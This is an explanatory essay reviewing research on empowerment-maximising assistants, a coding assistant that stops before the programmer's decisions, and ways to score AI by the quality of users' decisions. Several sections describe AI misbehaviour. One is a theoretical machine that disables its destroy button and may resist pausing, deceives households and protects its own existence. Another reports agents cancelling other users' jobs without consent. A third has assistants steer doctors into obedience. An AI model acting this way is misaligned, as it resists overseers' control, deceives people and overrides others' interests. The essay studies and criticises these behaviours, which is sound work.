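Someone can have a lot of influence and still not get what she wants. If the lift's two buttons were wired the wrong way round, the woman's choice of button would determine where she goes just as much as before, so her empowerment would be the same. But until she noticed the mistake, she would always arrive on the wrong floor.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish how much influence people could have, how much they actually exercise, and how likely they are to achieve their goals. They also measure "goal revelation", or how much an observer could learn about people's goals by watching what happens. In one of their examples, a person has two possible goals and an interface that works 90 per cent of the time, and an observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If the interface is rewired to deliver the opposite of what the person wants, the observer still learns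 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

A helper trained to maximise one of these quantities may neglect the others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that maximising empowerment can favour a board of useless switches over help that people need. In 1,000 randomly generated environments without such traps, the situation with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 58 per cent of the time.

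They conclude that only a measure of how well people can achieve their goals supports a guarantee. A high enough chance of success implies a certain amount of influence, but people can have that influence without being likely to succeed. However, measuring success requires someone to list possible goals, which brings back part of the problem that empowerment was meant to avoid. Listing goals that people might have is still easier than describing what one person wants.

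### Writing only the obvious code

The assistants considered so far moved blocks, onions and spacecraft. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help people write software. Such an assistant may suggest a large block of code that is mostly right but contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers' method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop before the programmer's next real decision. It works as follows:

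1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or fragment of code) that comes after the cut, given the code before it. The model receives only the code, without a description of the problem that the program solves.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one token at a time.
4. Find the longest continuation whose combined probability is above a chosen threshold.
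5. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, and the next five tokens have probabilities of 99, 98, 95, 90 and 30 per cent. The combined probability falls to 97 per cent after two tokens, 92 after three, 83 after four and 25 after five. The assistant therefore learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. The first four might complete the opening line of a loop, and the fifth might begin the instruction that the loop repeats.

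Empowerment measures how much people can influence what happens through their choices, and this influence can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will choose. If the next token is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the finished program, so the assistant can type it instead. But a choice can be hard to predict and still make little difference. The assistant might stop to let a programmer name a variable, although the program would run identically with any name.

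Training requires only finished programs, not ratings from users. Ellis and colleagues used 4,138 problems from programming competitions. Gemma, a language model made by Google, wrote the solutions, so the choices that the assistant learned to leave alone were made by another model, not by people.

Gemma also simulated the programmer in the first test, which used 554 new problems. At each turn, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens itself. It solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with an Empower assistant based on a small Llama model, and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative, an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens whatever they were.

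Ellis and colleagues give the average improvement as 192 per cent, but this seems to overstate the typical result. It is about the size of the largest gap in their tables, between 28.2 and 9.7 per cent, which appeared when a larger Llama model played the programmer. In that test the best alternative, an assistant with no extra training, reached 17.0 per cent, so Empower's lead over it was 66 per cent. With an assistant based on another model, Qwen3-8B, Empower led by only 21.8 per cent to 19.8 per cent. The researchers also didn't compare any of the assistants with the simulated programmer working alone, so some of Empower's advantage may have come from hindering the programmer less than the other assistants did.

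### What 18 programmers preferred

In the second test, 18 real people each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher present knew which was which.

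| Measure | Empower | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate. The difference in relevance could easily have been due to chance, but the difference in overall preference probably wasn't.

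Even so, people rejected more than nine out of ten suggestions from both assistants. They accepted roughly 17 of Empower's suggestions and dismissed about 190, compared with 21 accepted and 310 dismissed for the alternative. So the main benefit was probably fewer interruptions. This is still a modest gain in agency, because people can more easily solve a problem in their own way when they are interrupted less.

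The assistant in this study also had a looser stopping rule than the word "obvious" suggests. After a pilot study, the researchers set the probability threshold at one in 16 (about 6 per cent), compared with about 80 per cent in the simulations. A 40-token continuation could meet the lower threshold if each token was about 93 per cent likely. Each token would be fairly predictable, but the programmer would usually have written at least one of them differently.

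The study measured what people preferred, accepted and deleted. Preference is a form of approval, and approval has proved an unreliable guide when people like being flattered. There is less reason to distrust preferences here, because the assistant wasn't trained to win approval and the records of what people accepted and deleted are consistent with what they said they preferred. But the study doesn't show that participants solved more problems or became better programmers, and it covered only competition-style exercises, in which the goal is unusually clear.

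### Using a forecast to decide when to stop

Empower relies on prediction at every stage. One model predicts what a programmer will type, and the assistant learns to reproduce the text that was easiest to predict. Anyone who thinks prediction is inherently dehumanising must therefore also think that this assistant dehumanises programmers.

The coding assistant's predictions do not seem to dehumanise the programmer. A feed that ranks videos by predicted clicks uses its forecast to decide what to show someone. The coding assistant uses its forecast partly to decide when to stop, and it stops where the programmer is likely to have a decision to make. The case against prediction assumed that people's treatment will ignore whatever a model leaves out about them. Here the model leaves out why a programmer might choose one approach over another, so the assistant leaves that choice to the programmer.

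The model may still represent the programmer as a set of regularities with some gaps, as a critic could object, but that doesn't make the treatment dehumanising here. This one example is enough to refute the claim that prediction always dehumanises people, even if most companies use prediction quite differently.

The method would be less reassuring if it also changed the people it predicts. Training on finished programs does not reward the assistant for making programmers more predictable. But if they accept its suggestions, their code will come to resemble what the model predicts. If a company then retrained it on that code, the assistant might write longer continuations and leave programmers fewer choices, even if nobody intended this. Ellis and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

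A more basic limit of Empower's standard is that predictability doesn't show how much a choice matters to the person making it. Wedding guests know what the couple are about to say, but the couple still have to say it themselves. Someone who has voted for the same party for 30 years may still care a great deal about casting the vote. Empower's standard would hand over these choices first because they are so easy to predict.

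In a code editor this does little harm, because programmers have to press a key to accept a suggestion. Ellis and colleagues suggest going further, with agents that work out when a person would predictably take an action and then take it automatically. Such an agent might renew a user's subscription because she always has, even in a month when she meant to consider cancelling. Good forecasts would make this mistake rare, but designers would still need a separate rule for actions that require the user's consent however predictable they are, such as spending money or sending a message in her name.

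Code that a model can easily predict may be new to the person using it. An experienced programmer loses nothing when an assistant finishes a loop, but a beginner may need to write that loop several times to learn how loops work. Empowerment measures how much people can influence what happens over a given period. If that period is only the next few minutes, the measure leaves out what they will be able to do without the assistant next year.

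## What goes wrong when an AI maximises human empowerment?

Looking further ahead won't help an assistant whose measure of empowerment is flawed. The usual measure, channel capacity, counts every difference a person could make to the world, even those nobody would care about. It also doesn't account for people's mistakes, and it covers only one person at a time. Researchers have proposed fixes for all these faults, but some of them cause new problems.

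### Influence over things that don't matter

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate empowerment for their board of useless switches. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three turns in which to reach one. One machine lets the person use seven switches but blocks every route to the goals. The person can flip one switch or do nothing on each turn, so three turns with eight choices each give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another machine freezes the switches and opens the routes. The person can then reach any of the four goals on any of the three turns, or none, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

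An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore offer the switches, and adding more switches or turns would widen the gap without limit. A phone has a similar fault if its owner can arrange the icons in millions of ways but can't delete an app.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring people's ability to reach goals instead. They took the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, whose "capability approach" judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A goal in their theory is a set of states of the world that someone might want, such as all the states in which she is in the garden. Their machine doesn't try to find out which goal a person has. For each goal g on a long list, it estimates how likely the person would be to reach g from the present state s if she were trying to:

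C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g; otherwise C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state, and the average covers everything that might happen next. C is zero if the process ends before the person reaches the goal. The number γ is slightly less than 1, so delay reduces the score. If γ is 0.99 and the person is certain to reach a goal in ten steps, the goal's score is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

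A person's individual power combines the scores for all the goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The reliability preference, ζ, must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring the scores favours goals that people can reliably achieve. If we ignore delay, someone who can reach either of two rooms for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance of reaching whichever of four rooms she wants has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

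This solves the problem of the lift with swapped buttons, because the woman scores zero for both floors until she notices the mistake. It also solves the problem of the switches, provided they aren't on the list of goals.

That condition is hard to meet. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that designers don't have to choose a list. Every pattern of switches would then count. Three turns are enough to produce 64 patterns, which are worth 6 bits if the person makes no mistakes and delay doesn't matter. The open routes lead to only four goals, which together with the starting point are worth about 2.3 bits, so the useless board would again score higher. Heitzig and Potham accept that a list can distort the measure if it divides some goals more finely than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a machine could game the choice of goals.

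### Too many options

Channel capacity rises with every distinct option added to a menu, but Heitzig and Potham show that their measure rises only up to a point, because people with more options make more mistakes.

The model uses a number β, called rationality, to represent how reliably people choose what they want. The option a person wants has a weight of e^β, and every other option has a weight of 1. With k options, her chance of choosing the one she wants is e^β / (e^β + k − 1). If β is 2, e^β is about 7.39, so a person with six options chooses the one she wants 7.39/12.39, or 59.6 per cent, of the time. With a reliability preference of 2, her power is log₂(6 × 0.596²), or about 1.09 bits.

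| Options | Chance of choosing the right one | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

The best number of options is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 6.39 here, so the machine would offer about six. Twenty options would give her hardly more power than two.

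The number of options the machine offers depends heavily on β, its estimate of her rationality. It would offer two options if β were 1 and 19 if β were 3. A machine that underestimated people's rationality would therefore give them less choice, and they might never learn what it had left out. The formula also treats all mistakes alike, although someone who wanted a flat white would mind getting a latte less than getting a tomato juice.

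Psychologists have disagreed about how often people suffer from too much choice. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant overall effect after accounting for the circumstances of each experiment, whereas earlier reviews had found no such effect. The signs of overload included regret, lower satisfaction and delayed decisions. This supports the idea that a menu can be too long, but it doesn't support any fixed limit, such as six options.

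Companies have their own reasons to show people fewer options. In research on online recommenders summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers advise retailers to test how many items to recommend and find the most profitable number. That number may be quite different from the one that most empowers shoppers.

A machine could also help people choose well from a long menu, for instance by letting them search it. That seems better than hiding options, because people could still find the twentieth item. Heitzig and Potham allow β to vary with the situation, which would reward a machine for putting people in situations where they choose more carefully.

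### Checking that people mean it

People also give orders by mistake. Suppose someone who wants one of two things asks for the wrong one a tenth of the time. If the machine asks her to confirm, she gets the wrong thing only if she makes two mistakes in a row, which happens one time in a hundred. If her answers disagree, she starts again, which takes time.

Heitzig and Potham calculate how many times their machine should ask a user to confirm an instruction before obeying it. With a 1 per cent penalty for each step of delay, the user's chance of getting what she wants, adjusted for delay, is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. A machine that maximises channel capacity instead would have no reason to ask for confirmation.

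As people make more mistakes, the best number of questions for the machine to ask can rise and then fall, because people also fail to confirm orders that were right. But the machine must eventually obey, since people can't reach their goals if it never does. That makes it better than the assistant that kept asking an executive to reconsider offering Alex his job back.

### Helping one person at another's expense

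An assistant can increase its user's power by reducing someone else's. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms and leave the rest of the team with nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment, the influence of the actions that person actually takes, over a whole episode. A trained assistant has disempowered the bystander if this total is lower than with an assistant that acts at random.

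They also prove a condition under which the assistant must disempower the bystander. Some actions are trade-offs, which increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. The bystander loses overall if the trained assistant chooses more trade-offs than the random one and the extra losses exceed the bystander's gains elsewhere. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits reduce it by at least 3 bits in total. If the bystander gains no more than 2 bits elsewhere, the assistant has disempowered them. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses to do as well as on how crowded the room is.

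The researchers then generated 400 layouts on small grids, where boxes could block people's way. They trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Increases empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
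| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures range from 27 to 96 per cent overall, but only from 27 to 56 per cent for the assistants that increased empowerment. When the assistants were more powerful, inferring the user's goal was much worse for bystanders. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant trained to infer goals froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so there was less to gain from freezing them.

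The figures are harder to interpret because they compare the assistants with a random one. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it wouldn't have helped the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. So the figures include cases where the assistant failed to rescue the bystander as well as cases where it got in their way. The people were also simulated, on grids of 25 squares, so the rates are weak evidence of how often real assistants will do this.

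Current AI models can also harm other people's interests when they act for separate users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 16 simulated researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had a separate Claude Opus 5 agent, the group achieved 30 per cent of the maximum possible value, compared with 64 per cent when one agent served everyone. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per trial, while Opus 5 never did.

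Trials with this kind of interference usually produced more value for the group, so a measure of total value would reward it, even though the people whose jobs disappeared had no say. These agents were trying to complete jobs, not increase anyone's empowerment, so the study doesn't test that objective directly.

### Sharing power between people

The simplest fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximise the sum. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but users achieved less. Few people would pay for an assistant that gave strangers' interests the same weight as their own. The assistant would also need information about what every bystander can do.

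Adding up people's empowerment still allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham prevent this by turning each person's power into a penalty and adding up the penalties. In the simplest version, the penalty halves with every extra bit of power, so it is 1/2 for someone with 1 bit, 1/8 for 3 bits and 1/32 for 5. Two people with 3 bits each have a total penalty of 1/4. If one has 5 of those 6 bits and the other has 1, the total is 17/32, more than twice as large.

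This strongly protects people with little power. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking away the other's last bit.

Heitzig and Potham then combine these results over time, giving later moments less weight, and across possible futures. At both stages, very bad results count for more than equally large improvements, which discourages the machine from gambling with people's power. Because any measure of power is likely to miss something, they also want the machine to maximise the final score only "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always the best one.

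### Would it let people switch it off?

Being able to pause or destroy a machine is also a kind of power. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a pause button and a destroy button each add 1 bit of it. But people lose the machine's help for a while if they pause it, and for good if they destroy it. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the machine would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, unless people were likely to pause it often or would lose too much when they did.

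In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the machine's help and 90 without it. The machine disables its destroy button if the risk that she would use it is more than negligible. It leaves the pause button working if her chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven.

That threshold seems much too generous, because the proof uses a gentler penalty than the one the paper defines. If the penalty instead halves with each extra bit, and is set to 1 when the machine is running without a pause button, adding the button reduces it to 1/2 while the machine runs. But when the machine is paused, the person has 91 bits instead of 100, so the penalty is 2⁹, or 512. The button is then worth having only if she pauses the machine less than about once in a thousand steps.

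By either calculation, the more the machine helps people, the stronger its incentive to stop them from pausing it. This incentive depends on the machine's own estimate of how much it helps, so a machine that greatly overestimated its usefulness would have the strongest incentive to disable the pause button, even though people would have good reason to press it. Designers could sensibly put the button beyond the machine's control, but Heitzig and Potham hoped that such safety would follow from the objective without separate rules.

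### Misleading people to give them more power

Heitzig and Potham also concede that their machine might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose that during a drought, households will save water only if they think their neighbours are doing so. The machine could tell each household that the others had already cut back when none had. If everyone believed it, the reservoir would last longer and they would all be able to do more.

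The machine might also gain more power than it gives people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would protect its own existence, and it might take power from some people and give it to others. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power as the theory measures it.

I think the false beliefs are clearly undesirable. Like Kant's lying promise, the story about the neighbours works only on people who don't know it is false, and it prevents households from deciding for themselves whether to save water. A measure of power that rises when a machine deceives people does not include their capacity to choose for their own reasons.

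Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the machine when people's beliefs about one another differ from its forecasts, which would discourage this kind of lie. To stop people depending on the machine too much, they suggest making it assume a small chance that it will break down or start trying to reduce people's power. Neither fix follows from the original objective, so designers would have to notice each problem and add a fix for it.

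### The machine still has to predict people

Heitzig and Potham's machine has to predict what people would do if they wanted each thing on the list, though it needs no information about what they actually want. To work out whether a woman can reach the garden, it has to predict which button she would press in the lift if she wanted to go there. The length of the menu, the number of questions and the decision about the pause button all depend on these predictions.

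These forecasts are less intrusive than predicting what she will do tonight, because the machine can learn from people in general without guessing her current goal. They also include her goals, which critics say prediction leaves out. But errors in the forecasts still affect how the machine treats her. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" models of people that make the machine's results look better than they are, and they call for independent researchers to look for such faults.

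Nobody yet knows how well the method would work with real people. The 2026 paper analyses simple cases mathematically and leaves experiments for later work. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes ways to calculate the measure, exactly by working backwards from the end or approximately by reinforcement learning. Both require someone to supply a model of the world.

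### Locking the cigarettes away

A woman who is trying to give up smoking asks her flatmate to lock her cigarettes away until morning. Once he does, she can no longer choose whether to smoke that evening, so her empowerment for the evening falls from 1 bit to zero. A machine that maximised her empowerment at every moment would refuse this reasonable request, or would agree and then unlock the cigarettes later that evening.

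Heitzig and Potham's measure can allow for weak willpower, but it can still give a smoker less power when her cigarettes are locked away, even if that is what she asked for. Suppose that with the cigarettes in reach, she would certainly smoke if she wanted to, but would manage not to smoke only one evening in five if that were her goal. Squaring these chances and adding them gives 1 + 0.04 = 1.04. With the cigarettes locked away, she can't smoke and is certain to abstain, which gives 0 + 1 = 1, so her power is slightly lower.

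The answer changes if the list includes goals that smoking makes harder. Suppose she would have a 30 per cent chance of running a race next summer if she kept the cigarettes in reach, and an 80 per cent chance if they were locked away. The totals become 1.13 and 1.64, so locking them away raises her power from about 0.2 bits to about 0.7 bits.

But the same calculation could apply to her brother, who enjoys smoking and has never asked anyone to hide his cigarettes. The calculation doesn't depend on which goals he actually has, so the machine might lock his cigarettes away too. Heitzig and Potham expect their machine to provide the means of self-harm only if it predicts that the person most probably won't use them for that. If a machine treated cigarettes the same way, it would be managing the brother, in Strawson's sense, based on a prediction and without asking him.

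The woman's case is different because she made the request. Being able to have something locked away is also an option, and having it gives her more control over her life. Her example shows that having more options at every moment can leave people with less control overall, not that they want less of it.

To give her that control, the machine must keep its promise at eleven o'clock, even though breaking it then would give her more options. Heitzig and Potham prove that their machine would have reason to commit itself in advance, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. However, their proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and such a person would have little need to lock up her cigarettes.

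They also suggest giving more weight to the goals a person seems to have, and updating those weights as the machine learns more. That could distinguish the woman from her brother, but the machine would then have to work out what each of them wants.

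## Can an AI be judged by how well its users decide?

A woman who asks her flatmate to lock up her cigarettes has fewer options that evening, but she has probably made a good decision. This suggests that developers could reward an AI system for how well people decide with its help, instead of for how many options it leaves them. They would need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones that doesn't depend on luck.

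### A good decision can turn out badly

Suppose a friend offers you a bet on the roll of a die. You lose £10 if it shows a six and win £10 if it shows anything else. You would gain £6.67 on average, so you should take the bet if you can afford to lose £10. If the die then shows a six, you have lost money without making a mistake. Someone who bets their rent on a six at even odds and wins has made a bad decision and been lucky.

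This distinction is central to decision analysis, a field the engineer Ronald Howard named in the 1960s. Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the person could know when making it. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2016), in *Decision Quality*, list six requirements that people can check before they act. The table applies them to a woman with a job offer in another city, and adds ways an assistant could fail her.

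| Requirement | For the woman with the job offer | How an assistant could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | Asking whether she wants this job or just a different boss | Comparing salaries because she mentioned one |
| Creative alternatives | Considering a transfer within her company | Discussing only the offer |
| Relevant and reliable information | Finding out what flats cost there | Inventing a figure |
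| Clear values and trade-offs | Knowing how much she would miss her friends | Assuming that pay matters most |
| Sound reasoning | Drawing a conclusion that follows from the rest | Agreeing with whatever she says |
| Commitment to action | Answering before the offer expires | Raising new doubts every evening |

Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016) compares these requirements to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. If the woman has good information but doesn't know what she values, better figures on rent won't help her much. The consultancy also has people rate each requirement from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent is the point at which further improvement is no longer worthwhile, so even a five-second choice of sandwich can be excellent.

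The checklist is useful to people who want to decide well, but a developer couldn't safely train an assistant on it. Users rate their own decisions, so an assistant that praised their reasoning would raise the scores.

### The best that someone could have done

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures decisions without relying on people's opinions of themselves. In one example, someone decides whether to take an umbrella. She loses 100 points if she gets wet and 50 if she carries the umbrella on a dry day.

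Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. Without a forecast, she loses 30 points a day on average if she always leaves the umbrella at home (0.3 × 100), and 35 if she always takes it (0.7 × 50), so she should leave it. Now suppose a reliable forecast gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on four days in ten, and a 10 per cent chance on the rest. If she takes the umbrella only when the forecast is 60 per cent, her average loss falls to 14 points (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10). In general:

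R(V) = E[S(d*(V), ω)]

Here V is the information she has, ω is the weather, S is her payoff, and d*(V) is the choice with the best average payoff given that information. R(V) is the best average payoff anyone could get using V. It is −30 without the forecast and −14 with it, so the forecast is worth up to 16 points a day. If her actual choices average −22, she has gained half of that.

She might leave the umbrella at home because of a 10 per cent forecast and get soaked. The method still counts her decision as right, because leaving the umbrella is the best policy for days with that forecast. It assumes only that we can calculate what a perfectly rational person would have achieved, not that people are perfectly rational.

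### The doctor who would do better by obeying

Suppose a junior doctor has to say whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. Working alone, she is right about 70 of them, and an AI is right about 80.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 20 | 10 |

She and the AI disagree about 30 X-rays. If she could always tell which of them to believe, she would get 90 right. She gets 70 right alone and 78 with the AI's help, so she has gained 8 of a possible 20 points. She would get 80 right if she accepted everything the AI suggested.

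If a developer rewarded the AI for the number of correct final answers, the AI could improve its score by getting the doctor to obey it. It might learn to sound more certain or to leave out reasons for doubt. Her patients would get slightly better diagnoses, but her own reasons would no longer affect them. A user's decisions can therefore improve while she loses agency.

Researchers often call a person's reliance on an AI appropriate if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition leads to contradictions. When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to trust the AI too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the pair's errors came from accepting bad advice, which suggests too much trust.

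Their solution measures how often people follow the AI separately from whether they follow it in the right cases. A doctor who sides with the AI in only 14 of the 30 disagreements can score at most 84, even if she chooses those 14 perfectly. If she scores 78, she has lost six points by following the AI too rarely and another six by choosing the wrong cases.

| Disagreements in which the doctor follows the AI | Score | Lost by following too often or too rarely | Lost by choosing the wrong cases |
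|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 30 | 78 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 of 30 | 78 | 0 | 12 |
| 30 of 30 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

Advice to trust the AI more might help the doctor in the top row. The doctor in the middle row already follows the AI as often as she should, but needs help recognising its mistakes.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help and did better than either could alone. The original researchers thought explanations hadn't improved results further because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that excessive reliance lowered people's performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even combining their judgments perfectly would hardly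 have beaten the AI alone.

Other human-AI pairs do much worse than the AI alone. When more than 5,000 people tried to spot deepfake videos, their unaided judgements captured about 15 per cent of the value of the available information, by the measure in the umbrella example. The AI's predictions captured about 65 per cent, but people who saw those predictions reached only 30 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76 per cent on written cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

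GPT-4 is now an old model, and people can improve less on better ones. If an AI read 95 of 100 X-rays correctly and the doctor were right about only one of the other five, together they could get at most 96 right. Accuracy is therefore a weak long-term reason for keeping people involved. Perhaps the doctor should accept the AI's reading of an X-ray. But a patient's decision about whether to have an operation depends on what she wants from the rest of her life.

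### Rewarding an AI for what it adds

The most accurate AI isn't always the most useful. Another AI might also read 80 X-rays correctly, including all 70 that the doctor gets right by herself. It could raise her score by at most ten points, half as much as the original AI could. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this gain the AI's marginal value, and notes that making an AI more accurate may hardly increase it. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that if an AI's errors tend to occur where people do well, people can use its advice in ways that guarantee an improvement on average.

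In a 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people who guessed house prices before and after seeing an AI's estimate. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two facts about each house that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. That AI reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the other's 6.0. The reduction rose to 6.9 points when the screen also highlighted where the AI had information that people usually missed. So an AI that has information people lack may give them little extra help unless they can see what it adds.

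Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, made this extra value into a training objective. In one of their tasks, an image model estimates from an X-ray how likely a patient is to have a heart problem. A language model then reads the radiologist's report and lists findings that the estimate seems to have missed, such as an enlarged heart. Training works roughly as follows:

1. A language model lists the findings that appear in thousands of past reports.
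2. A statistical model estimates how each combination of findings and image score relates to the true diagnosis, which the researchers take from blood tests.
3. The assistant earns a reward for listing findings that would improve the best possible decision. It earns nothing for findings that aren't in the report, and full marks for listing none when none would help.

Unlike a count of correct final answers, this reward depends on what an ideal doctor could do with the findings, so the assistant can't increase it by making real doctors more obedient or easier to predict. It also has the assistant give doctors facts they can check instead of a verdict.

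However, the training reward depends on each patient's actual diagnosis, so the assistant can do best by listing only findings that support it. Doctors might then decide more accurately, but from a one-sided account. A tired doctor may also be unable to use findings that an ideal doctor would understand.

### Rewarding accuracy and learning

Instead of changing what an AI tells people, developers can change when it helps them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to choose exercises for fictional characters. For each question, a program chose between giving no help, offering help on request, giving an explanation without an answer, and recommending an answer with an explanation. It learned from the records of 142 earlier participants using this reward:

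Reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy now + λ × accuracy later without help

With λ at 0, the program optimised only for the current answers and tended to withhold help where the AI was likely to be wrong. With λ at 1, it optimised only for what people could do afterwards.

The researchers tested these programs in experiments with 316 and 964 people. When the program aimed at current accuracy, some users did better with its help than the AI did alone. In the smaller experiment, these were people who enjoy hard thinking, who scored 75 per cent to the AI's 71. In the larger one, they were people who don't enjoy hard thinking, who scored 77 per cent to the AI's 73.

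Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, the program that aimed at learning taught more than the accuracy program did, but only to people who don't enjoy hard thinking. The larger experiment found no significant difference for anyone. People practised less in that experiment, and the explanations covered facts about exercise but not how to weigh a character's goals against their preferences. Explanations without answers taught people who don't enjoy hard thinking more than recommendations did, but also led them to repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

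*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti and Donahue, 2025) analyses a similar trade-off mathematically. Suppose an AI can point a loan officer either to familiar facts, which lead to the right decision 75 per cent of the time, or to more informative facts that the officer doesn't yet know how to use. The informative facts lead to the right decision 65 per cent of the time for the first ten loans and 85 per cent after that, so they produce more right decisions overall only if the officer handles more than 20 loans. A company that judges its software after a week's trial may therefore never choose the version that teaches people.

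### Teaching people instead of nudging them

Psychologists have had a similar debate about public policy. A nudge, such as making an option the default, steers people towards that option while leaving them free to choose another. Its defenders call their philosophy libertarian paternalism. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) contrasts nudges with boosts, which improve people's ability to decide for themselves.

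In *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken*, Herzog and Hertwig's example of a boost is teaching people to ask for the absolute figures when they are told that a treatment increases a risk by 100 per cent. The risk may have risen from one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. A health app could nudge a user by preselecting the treatment its designers prefer. Or it could teach her to ask for the absolute figures, which she could then do when reading a newspaper, talking to her doctor or even challenging the app.

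A boost fits Kant's standard well because it still works when people know what it is for. But it takes effort, and nobody can learn enough medicine to judge every treatment. A company that profits from people's confusion also has little reason to reduce it. For example, a shop whose customers fall for "50 per cent more free" would lose sales by teaching them to compare prices per kilo.

### Testing people without the AI

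People have to work without an assistant before anyone can tell whether it taught them anything. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults access to GPT-5 while they solved problems, then removed it without warning and set everyone three more. The first of their three experiments probably exaggerated the harm, because people with the AI could meet the entry requirement without understanding fractions. The second fixed this by testing everyone's skills beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension problems.

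In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Some could use AI. A week later, the students took a test without AI.

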